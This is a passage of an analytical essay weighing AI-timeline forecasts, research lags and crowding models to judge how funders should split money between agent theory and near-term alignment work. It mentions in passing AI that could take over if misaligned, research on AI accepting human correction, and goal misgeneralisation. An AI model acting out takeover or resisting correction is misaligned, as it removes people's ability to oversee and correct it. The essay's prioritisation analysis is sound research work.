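Kokotajlo has revised his forecast three times since Ord's essay, each time to an earlier date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. By August his median was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027, according to a reader who quoted the figures under the project's next update. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Kokotajlo, put the chance before 2028 at 35–65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working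 without AI.

The November change came mostly from one study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It tracked a score that combines many tests, most of them with answers that a computer can check. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the questions are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It did not think that faster growth in computing power explained the speedup, but left its evidence for this out of the public report.

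Lifland and colleagues calculated that if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When they kept only the runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

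These results support one another less than they seem to, because several use data from the same company. If the speed-up were 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.08, and there would be little reason to revise anything. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the change went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

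Kokotajlo's median had moved before. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs it as about 2070 as of 2018, 2050 as of early 2020 and 2030 as of November 2020. Someone who started a thirty-year research programme in 2018 because of his median would have had reason to abandon it less than three years later. Part of the change may be due to a change in definition, since the November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" and the earlier ones were for human-level AI.

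### The same word for different events

The most common mistake in comparing forecasts is to treat different milestones as the same. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He uses the term for AI that can do roughly the kinds of mental task that people typically can. Ord's milestone is much more demanding, so Legg's 65% for before 2028 and Ord's 10% for early 2029 could both be sensible.

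In a reply to Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. *Timelines to what?*, in the newsletter Multiplier, converts these to September 2028 and March 2031. Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, is often cited as someone who expects AI late. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he now gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert arrives before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

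*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. They were asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They answered in April and May, before METR's study. Requiring AI to beat these professionals in every such occupation is also a demanding test, and AI could be dangerous or transform science while still worse than a good professional in a few jobs.

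METR's other well-known measurement, the time horizon, does not give an arrival date. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If their time horizons keep doubling at METR's estimated rate, they would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, after 6.2 more doublings, in the autumn of 2028. With the 5.5-month doubling time that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed until this spring, they would get there a year later.

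Nobody knows what length of task AI would have to complete to count as transformative. In August the AI Futures Project added forecasting methods that don't use time horizons, partly because it was unclear what finite horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed at which people and organisations change, rather than AI's capability, will determine how soon its effects arrive. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, METR's doubling time is weak evidence of how soon AI could replace researchers.

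How far their argument delays arrival depends on which event is being forecast. Hospitals, courts and factories have to change before AI can put half the population out of work. AI that could take over if misaligned requires much less, perhaps only one careless company. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives arguments for both a short and a long gap between AGI and its wide use. AGI could handle its own adoption, including planning how to train a company's staff to use it, but regulation could delay wide use for years.

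### From forecasts to four periods

Before a funder can use these forecasts, someone has to choose the event after which more research no longer matters. Mowshowitz lists several candidates, from AI taking over AI research to everyone being dead. The most relevant to a theorist is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Few people forecast it directly. Transformative AI in Ord's sense is a reasonable substitute, though if takeoff is slow it comes too long before the point of no return.

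Several of Ord's readers pointed out that his markers for the arrival of AI could come years apart. One of them noted that historians date the end of the Middle Ages by events such as the fall of Constantinople in 1453 and Luther's theses in 1517, and that someone could average the dates. An error of a year or two matters less if the forecast uses periods of several years. Four periods are enough here: before 2029, 2029–2032, 2033–2036 and later. They roughly match US presidential terms.

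Ord's forecast needs no conversion. He gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by about March 2029, 20% by March 2031 and 50% by 2038. Interpolating between these points gives about 10% before 2029, 28% by the end of 2032 and 44% by the end of 2036. The four periods therefore get 10% (before 2029), 18% (2029 to 2032), 16% (2033 to 2036) and 56% (after 2036).

Greenblatt's event comes before Ord's because AI that automates AI research still has to produce the more powerful AI. The example below adds a year for that step. Mowshowitz expects it to be quick, while Kapoor and his co-authors would want a longer gap.

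Lifland and colleagues' figures need a different correction because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and one may have begun. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model and has imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. The example uses a 50% probability of arrival before 2028, the middle of the group's range, and 60% by the end of that year. It also assumes a one in four chance of a slowdown that delays arrival by four years.

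The table's later periods for Greenblatt, Erdil, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and Lifland and colleagues are guesses that roughly extend what they said. Greenblatt and Erdil each gave two points on their curves, and the panel gave only medians.

| Forecast | Converted to transformative AI by | Weight | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Allowing for a slowdown | 20% | 45% | 34% | 10% | 11% |
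| Greenblatt | Adding one year | 25% | 18% | 38% | 14% | 30% |
| Ord | No change | 25% | 10% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| Erdil | No change | 20% | 20% | 12% | 10% | 58% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No change | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Weighted average | | | 21% | 24% | 12% | 43% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the weighted average of the figures above it. For the period before 2029, that is 0.20 × 45 + 0.25 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 5 = 20.5. The method averages probabilities rather than dates because averaging the five medians would lose the tails of the distributions.

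The median of the combined distribution falls in 2034. Planning for 2034 alone ignores a 21% chance that AI arrives before 2029 and a 43% chance that it arrives after 2036. Multiplier shows how planning on the median distorts even a small decision, using the example of someone choosing between starting a policy job in 2027 and first taking a two-year degree that would make them 40% more effective. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years at 1.4, which is also seven. When the calculation uses a spread of dates instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead, because its benefit lasts longer if AI comes late. *Timelines to what?* then weights the periods by how many important decisions fall in each.

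### Choosing the weights

The weights given to different forecasts are a matter of judgement, and Epoch AI said so when it reviewed the main forecasts in 2023. It combined them using its staff's subjective weights and warned that these did not necessarily match the staff's overall views.

Track records help a little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The example therefore gives the Forecasting Research Institute's panel a weight of only 10%, although the panel also included experts. But eighteen months of faster-than-expected progress is weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Todd also found his own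 forecast, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, too slow.

Assigning weights to different dates also makes it easy to choose whichever date suits one's work. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Agent theorists have a reason to favour late dates, while people who work on current systems have a reason to favour early ones. One of Ord's readers complained that Anthropic and others use early dates to justify pushing AI forward.

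One precaution is to set the weights before calculating the answer. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did something similar in August, when they tried not to look at their model's results while choosing its inputs. Another precaution is to check how much the answer changes with different weights. If Lifland and colleagues get 60% of the weight in the table and the others get 10% each, the chance of arrival after 2036 falls from 43% to just under 30%. With all the weight on Lifland and colleagues, it is 11%.

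With the invented payoffs used earlier, the next dollar was better spent on agent theory once the chance of late arrival reached about 17%. If "late" means after 2036, the mixed weights put that chance well above 17%, but Lifland and colleagues' forecast alone puts it below. If "late" begins in 2033, their forecast gives 21%, which is also above the threshold. So the cut-off can matter as much as the weights, and the right cut-off depends on how long the theory takes.

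### Does disagreement require a broad distribution?

Some readers rejected Ord's claim that disagreement between experts means everyone should be very unsure. One thought Ord should have narrowed his range at least to something like Lifland's. Greenblatt accepted that the distribution should span a wide range, but said that deferring to other experts made his own only "a bit wider", with a somewhat later median. He still thought most people should focus on early arrival, mainly because he believed work would have more influence in that case.

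Disagreement among forecasters is a strong reason for doubt when they are equally well informed. But METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered months before METR published anything about it. Giving both forecasts equal weight would ignore this difference in information. The experts also share evidence and read one another's work, so their five forecasts are not independent.

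This objection doesn't apply to Ord's other reason, which doesn't depend on deferring to anyone. In March, even Kokotajlo's distribution had a tail that ran past 2050. His forecast is now much more concentrated on the next two years, and a funder who finds METR's evidence convincing can reasonably follow him. That funder would still need to allow for a deliberate slowdown, which his group's figures leave out and which no one can predict from METR's data.

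A broad distribution can also favor early arrival. The mixture in the table has a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2032, and someone could raise that to 60% and still keep a serious chance of arrival after 2036. Mowshowitz, who finds 2027 a realistic possibility, says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback for a later arrival.

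## Estimating how long the theory takes and how long it stays useful

If a project will take exactly L years, its chance of being in time is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived L years from now. Nobody knows L for agent theory, so the calculation adds up the possibilities:

chance of being in time = sum over all L of (probability that the lag is L) × (probability that AI has not arrived after L years).

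In *Broad Timelines*, Ord works through the simplest case, a book with a fixed lag. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published and then wait a year or more for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he used to think there was no time left for another book.

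A theory project that needs until January 2037 loses much more. Kokotajlo's March distribution gave it a 24% chance of finishing in time, and Ord's gives it about 56%. The last column of the table shows how many times more valuable the slow project would have to be, ignoring the deadline, to be worth as much as a project with an immediate benefit.

| Forecast | In time if ready by the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 | By the end of 2036 | Advantage needed by a project ready at the end of 2036 |
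|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 72% | 37% | 24% | 4.2 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, allowing for a slowdown | 55% | 21% | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Ord | 90% | 72% | 56% | 1.8 times |
| Weighted average of five forecasts | 79% | 55% | 43% | 2.3 times |

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it stays the best about half the time even after this discount, because the best option is often several times better than the next one. That is plausible on his figures, where it only has to be 1.8 times as good as the next one. On Lifland and colleagues' figures, it has to be nine times as good, and few projects are.

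The table leaves out takeoff. If takeoff lasts two years, a ten-year project is in time as long as AI stays away for eight.

### What theorists expected and what happened

John Wentworth has published regular accounts of his progress, so readers can compare his estimates with what happened. He studies natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries of a physical system are useful to any kind of mind. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time even a superintelligence can predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. If AI systems also rely on summaries like these, people might learn to find them inside a neural network, pick out one that describes a good goal, and get the system to pursue it.

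In *The Plan* (December 2021), Wentworth gave this approach a better than even chance of working in time, although his median date for AGI was only ten to fifteen years away. He expected alignment researchers to settle on their basic questions and tools within about five years. A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he said he had privately estimated eight years, about three to develop the core concepts and five to turn them into something that works in practice. That would mean finishing at the end of 2029.

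After one year Wentworth thought the theory was ahead of schedule and the practice slightly behind. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but did not. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that used the theory. It worked badly, and they learned so little from it that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on its basic questions. He also thought that he and Lorell would have to become three or four times as productive to be on track.

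Their main result is the definition of a natural latent. A quantity is a natural latent if it can be learned from each of many separate parts of a system and if, once someone knows it, the parts carry no further information about one another. The energy of the gas is an example, because an observer can work it out roughly from any of many small regions. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth writes that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and that the search for the next one is "wide open, very exploratory". He had allowed three years for the core concepts, and they were still incomplete after four.

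His figures also suggest how long the rest might take. If being on track in 2024 meant finishing within about ten years, when he expected AGI if current methods stalled, then two people working at their existing pace would need thirty to forty years. This estimate reads a lot into a rough remark, but it puts completion well after the end of 2029.

Wentworth thinks that incomplete understanding is already worth more than other alignment work, so he doesn't need to finish the theory. In 2021 he said he would change course only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, which is about how long he would need to build something from whatever understanding existed. If he is right, the lag for each partial result is the time it takes to find plus about two years. Kokotajlo's August median forecast, November 2028, is now less than two years away. Someone who believed it and followed Wentworth's 2021 rule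 would already have stopped doing theory. Wentworth's more recent plan is to hand some work to AI if time is short, but to stay on the foundations until very late, because people will still need to tell real progress from rubbish.

MIRI's record is mixed in a similar way. *Logical Induction* came out three years after MIRI turned to mathematics. MIRI was already working on the problem of trusting a successor in 2013, and that problem still has only partial solutions. Interruptions also lengthen the lag. MIRI (2024) reports that it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski reports that the decision to close the agent theory team, and then his search for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of that year.

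### How long other sciences take

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long medical research takes to reach patients and found that the often-quoted figure of 17 years is much less reliable than it sounds. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, but they measured different stretches of the process. One was the sum of results from several separate studies, and a more careful sum gave a range of 17 to 23 years.

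The spread around the average is more useful to a funder than the average itself. One study in the review measured the time between the science that made a drug possible and the drug reaching the market. The typical lag was 28 years, with a range of 11 to 67. Another traced heavily cited medical work back to the first description of the idea and found a median lag of 24 years, with the middle half of cases between 14 and 44. A study of new statistical methods in medicine may be the closest comparison to agent theory. It found that a paper introducing a method took four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining a method could collect 500 in the same time. A theorem may therefore reach its users sooner if somebody also writes a good explanation of it.

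Lags also depend on how mature a field is. In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer*, McNamee and Ledley (2017) studied the technologies behind 138 cancer drugs. Regulators first approved targeted and biological drugs an average of 44 years after the underlying technology began to grow, but only 14 years after it had become established. Agent theory still lacks an agreed set of questions and tools, so 44 years is the fairer comparison. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and that some take much longer. For clean energy, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* puts the average delay between a scientific publication and a patent that draws on it at about eight years, up from about five in the 1980s, and going from a patent to a working power plant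 takes longer still.

These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Medical lags include clinical trials and official approval, which a theorem doesn't need. They can also shrink in an emergency, and *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how a vaccine might take 17 months rather than 17 years. But many of the studies start from a successful product and work backwards, so they leave out research that never led to anything.

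### How hard the problems are

A theory can arrive in time only if someone can find it. The best evidence on whether someone can is how far agent theorists have got toward the goals they set.

| What theorists wanted | Best result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible odds on unproved mathematics | Logical induction, 2016 | A practical algorithm, with guarantees that hold before the long run |
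| Good choices by an agent inside its own world | An exact statement of how a proof-searching program goes wrong | An account of what would have happened if it had acted differently |
| Justified trust in a smarter successor | Positive results for a few limited kinds of decision-maker | Conditions that apply to a real AI system |
| A limit on how hard an agent optimises | The quantilizer, 2015 | A source of safe actions, and successors that keep the limit |
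| An AI that accepts human correction | Failed attempts that show where the difficulty lies | A definition that works |
| Summaries of the world that any mind would use | Natural latents | The laws that connect the summaries, and how neural networks store them |

Only the first goal has a result that theorists broadly regard as a solution, and that result is partial. MIRI's researchers found that accepting correction conflicts with the standard model of a rational agent, which always picks the action it judges to have the best expected result. This did not discourage Wentworth. In 2022 he wrote that people had tried a few hacks that failed, which is little evidence about whether a better approach exists.

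The effort was also small. By one rough count, MIRI had on average about four publicly visible agent theorists over the decade before Wentworth wrote his plan, or around forty person-years of work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on that topic today. The record is therefore weak evidence that the problems cannot be solved, but stronger evidence that a group of this size, working in this way, will not solve them within ten years.

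Wentworth blames MIRI's slow progress partly on its choice of questions. MIRI asked how to design an AI with provable guarantees, so it studied agents that search for proofs, which are poor models of bacteria or markets. He expects a theory of agents in general to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning offer many examples to test it against. That was a reasonable hope in 2021. Five years later, his approach has progressed faster than MIRI's on one concept but has run into the same difficulty in applying it.

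Wentworth's critics doubt that natural latents are as big a step as he thinks. One commenter on the 2025 update thought the concept lumped together things that differ in important ways, and compared him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another, who ranked Wentworth very highly as a thinker on alignment, guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and that most of the work was still to be done.

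Influence is another sign of progress, but it is hard to measure. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, said that many of the theory team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. When readers asked Manheim for examples of theory that had shaped work on real systems, he named research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. He traced this research to earlier work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. One reader objected that the early work on Goodhart's law was conceptual and hardly mathematical. The example suggests that the field's informal ideas spread faster than its theorems.

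Mathematical conjectures provide an old base rate for how hard the theory might be. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by AI Impacts, used the dates when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved to estimate a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, a notable conjecture has a 7% chance of being resolved within ten years and a 19% chance within thirty. AI Impacts warned that biases probably distort the figure. One likely bias is that conjectures often become famous because they are hard.

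The list dates from 2014, with an update in 2020, before AI systems began to settle open problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said such models were changing mathematical research dramatically. The old half-life is therefore far too long for problems with exact statements. These models help agent theory less while researchers are still searching for its definitions.

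Some people expect the theory to take a very long time. In an online debate about whether alignment work could wait, one participant argued that the safest approaches depend on hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more to solve even if people started now. On that view, even a century's warning would not be too long, and starting when AI was clearly ten years away would be hopeless. The opponent doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin once people could see what the relevant systems looked like.

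If the first participant is right, work on the theory should start early, but the theory will probably still arrive after transformative AI. Ord's distribution gives only a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than 100 years, and most of the other forecasters would give less. So if the theory would take a century, that is a better argument for slowing AI down than for funding theorists at the present pace.

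### Putting the lag and the difficulty together

The evidence supports a wide spread of lags, with Wentworth's original schedule of eight years at the optimistic end and the 44 years from cancer research well within the range. The next table combines one such spread, which assumes the theory works, with the weighted average of the arrival forecasts. That average stops at 2036, so the 20% for 2056 is a guess. Ord's distribution alone would give about a third.

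| Theory ready by the end of | Probability of this lag | AI not yet arrived | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 79% | 4% |
| 2032 | 15% | 55% | 8% |
| 2036 | 25% | 43% | 11% |
| 2056 | 55% | 20% | 11% |
| Total | 100% | | 34% |

The average lag here is 20 years. Using that average alone would give a chance of about 30%, which is slightly too low because the quick cases raise the chance more than the slow ones lower it. Two thirds of the total chance comes from the cases where the theory is ready within ten years, which have a 45% probability.

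The lag and the arrival date are related, but the formula treats them as independent. If theorists finish by 2032 because AI has become very good at research, transformative AI is probably close as well, and 55% is too high for that row. A long pause has the opposite effect, because it delays AI while theorists keep working.

The 34% is only the chance that the theory arrives in time, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that the theory can work. MIRI's leaders would put that second chance very low, and even Wentworth, who believes in the programme, put the odds of a good outcome below half at the end of 2024. If someone outside the field puts it at 5% to 30%, the total is about 2% to 10%. Any estimate of how much good a dollar of theory does, such as the 5 units used earlier for late arrivals, also has to include the chance of success. If that chance is one in ten, an average of 5 units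 means 50 units when the theory works.

### How long results stay useful

Work that is finished early has to wait, and may go out of date before anyone needs it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, needed a figure for this loss in their model of when funders should spend. They asked how much of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. If the loss is steady, the share left after t years is e^(−δt), where δ is the yearly rate. Leaving 30% after the 38 years they assumed means a rate of about 3%, and leaving 1% means about 12%. (The gap between 2022 and 2050 is 28 years, which would raise the rates to about 4% and 16%.)

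They assumed that research as a whole loses 3% of its value a year, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. Cook, who chose the figures, said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five. For comparison, he guessed that influence over AI companies fades by 25% a year, which halves it in under three years.

The rate matters a great deal if AI comes late. After twenty years, research that loses 12% of its value a year keeps 9%, while research that loses 3% a year keeps 55%. In the earlier example, near-term work was worth 0.1 units if AI arrived late, which is about right for a loss of 12% a year over twenty years. At 3%, it would be worth 0.55 units, and its expected value would rise from 0.82 to 0.91, only slightly below agent theory's 1.0.

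Theory ought to last longer if it does not depend on how an AI system is built. Löb's theorem was 58 years old when MIRI's researchers used it in 2013. Near-term work may not last as long. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed, and he recommends less enthusiasm for approaches that fit the details of today's world. Wentworth worries that findings about simpler models could stay true but stop mattering. A model that reasons at length may work like a whole society of simpler models talking to one another, so the connection between its individual words and its effects on the world could be very different from a simpler model's.

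Theory can also lose its relevance in the same way. MIRI's proof-searching agents are as well defined as in 2013, but the AI systems that companies built learn from examples and do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. The theorists had not committed to any particular machine, but they had assumed a certain kind of mind. Löb's theorem is also an unusually favorable example, because people remember the old theorems that turned out to be useful.

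Greenblatt disagrees that long-range work is generally more durable. In his reply to Ord, he wrote that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers well to long ones, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. He gave no examples. Both views may hold, since methods such as careful testing can stay useful longer than the models researchers first tried them on, even when the particular findings don't.

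It seems a fair guess that general theory loses 1% to 5% of its value a year, and findings about particular models lose 3% to 12%. The ranges overlap because nobody has measured either rate. At those rates, theory would keep between 37% and 82% of its value after a twenty-year wait.

All these rates hold only if somebody still understands the work. Cook and Corlouer list forgotten research as one source of loss, and in a field with a handful of people it may be the largest. Wentworth thought in 2022 that his training programme saved newcomers at least three years they would otherwise spend on the same few bad ideas that everyone has first. Much of what the programme teaches is in people's heads rather than in papers. If the current theorists leave and a funder revives the field ten years later, the new recruits may have to spend years on those bad ideas again.

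## Adjusting for how much influence work has in early and late futures

Having a theory ready in time matters only if it changes the outcome, and an extra researcher can do more to change it in some futures than in others. If AI were equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2045, and ten times as many people would have worked on alignment by the later date, an extra researcher would make up a much larger share of the 2030 effort. A funder who looked only at the probabilities would split the money equally between the two scenarios and probably achieve less with it.

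### How crowding lowers the value of extra work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this idea into a formula while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared an early future, S, in which AI of roughly human ability arrives within 20 years, with a late one, L, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years out. The value of one more unit of work aimed at S, divided by the value of one more unit aimed at L, is

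p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The p terms are the probabilities of the two futures. The n terms measure how relevant today's work will be in each future, given how well people can foresee what that future will need. The r terms are the total work that everyone will have done on each problem by the time they need a solution. The late total is in the numerator because a larger total makes each extra unit of work worth less.

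The formula assumes logarithmic returns, so every doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains the reasoning for problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to within a factor of ten. Suppose agent theory needs somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. There are four such steps, so each one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it goes from 10 researcher-years to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. One more researcher-year therefore adds about 0.1 percentage points when the total is 100, and about 0.001 when the total is 10,000.

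The formula counts only the total at the deadline. A theorist's year of work raises that total by one whether it is done now or in 2040, so today's theorist gets no extra credit for working while the field is nearly empty.

Cotton-Barratt reached the same logarithmic rule for whole research fields. If a field has about as many problems that take ten years as take a hundred or a thousand, each tenfold rise in effort solves about as many new problems as the last one. This holds roughly whether researchers start with the best problems or the easiest. If they work on everything at once, returns fall more slowly. In his example with 100 problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4. Under the logarithmic rule, it would fall by a factor of 2.

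He warned that the rule can break down when a field is new, and he excluded fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest. Both exceptions probably apply to agent theory. Taken literally, the rule makes the first researcher in an empty field almost infinitely valuable, although someone working alone may never get far enough to produce anything useful. The field's small size is therefore a weaker reason to fund it than the formula implies.

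In the full version of Cotton-Barratt's model, uncertainty about how hard a problem is can reduce the value of extra work far less than doubt that a solution exists. Spreading the possible difficulty over six orders of magnitude instead of three only halves the value, while a one in ten chance that a solution exists cuts it to a tenth. For agent theory, the probability that it works at all, which an outsider might put at 5% to 30%, therefore matters more than a guess at how many researcher-years it would take.

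### The 2015 answer with today's dates

Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues for the inputs. After a discussion, eight of them estimated the ratio of the probability of early arrival to that of late arrival, with a median of 0.22. Five estimated the other two ratios without discussion, and the medians were 1.5 for foresight and 10 for crowding, both favouring early work. Multiplying the three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early-aimed work is about three times as valuable per unit as late-aimed work, despite the lower estimated probability of early arrival.

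That version assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially in proportion to the work already done, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, a 1% boost is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. Foresight and crowding then no longer matter, and the comparison depends only on the ratio of probabilities (0.22) and the ratio of work done so far. His colleagues thought that people had done about three times as much work on the late problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-aimed work is worth about one and a half times as much as early-aimed work. He expected the truth to lie between the two versions, and thought late-aimed work was useful mainly for attracting more people.

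In 2015, "within 20 years" meant by 2035. The nearest cut-off in the combined forecast is the end of 2036, with 57% of the probability before it and 43% after, a ratio of 1.3. The table keeps the other inputs at their 2015 values.

| Forecast | Early probability ÷ late probability | If others' work is fixed | If work attracts more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
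| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.33 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Erdil | 0.72 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Ord | 0.79 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Greenblatt | 2.3 | 35 | 7 |
| Lifland and colleagues, allowing for a slowdown | 8.1 | 121 | 24 |
| Weighted average | 1.3 | 20 | 4 |

A number above 1 favours early-aimed work. Even the panel with the latest dates now thinks early arrival is relatively more likely than the Oxford researchers did in 2015. Ord's forecast gives 12 and 2.4, even though his median was still 2038 when he spoke to Wiblin, an interviewer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The most extreme figures come from Lifland and colleagues, who calculate that AI is already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

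The other inputs are also out of date, and the ratio of past work is probably the most outdated. Near-term alignment work has grown a great deal since 2015, while agent theory has lost the team that MIRI built. If people have now done three times as much work on the early problem as on the late one, that ratio changes from 3 to 1/3, and the weighted average becomes 1.3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.44. Work aimed at late futures would then be a little over twice as valuable as work aimed at early ones, with the same assumed arrival dates.

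The result also depends heavily on how fast returns fall. If the value of the next unit fell only with the square root of the total, a tenfold difference in crowding would change that value by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10. The 2015 answer would then drop from 3.3 to 1.04, which is almost no preference. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues also gave widely different answers for the inputs. Multiplying the lowest answer for each input gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He concluded that early and late work were probably of similar value, meaning that neither beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that a very good opportunity of one kind usually beats a typical one of the other. His models support that conclusion much better than they support any particular ratio.

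### How much a good outcome is worth at each date

Cotton-Barratt gave averting a catastrophe the same value whenever it happened. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor at Forethought asked whether the future saved would be equally good at every date. They compared their 2027, 2035 and 2045 worlds, assuming that AI does not take over in any of them.

Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities: that power does not end up with fewer than 20 people; that no other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, does lasting damage; that enough of the people in charge have good enough values; and that they do not go wrong in thinking those values through or in bargaining with others. Taylor put these at 76%, 97%, 57% and 50% for 2027, which gives 0.21, and at 80%, 96%, 65% and 55% for 2035, which gives 0.27. On her figures, a future with automated AI research in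 2035 is worth 1.29 times one with it in 2027. MacAskill got 0.068 and 0.044, a ratio of 1.54.

Both valued 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because they thought China was more likely to lead by then and that a Chinese lead was more likely to put power in very few hands. One reader called the premise that America would lose its lead nearly unexplained. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 she reports, so the ratio of 2035 to 2045 should be about 1.75 instead of 1.93.

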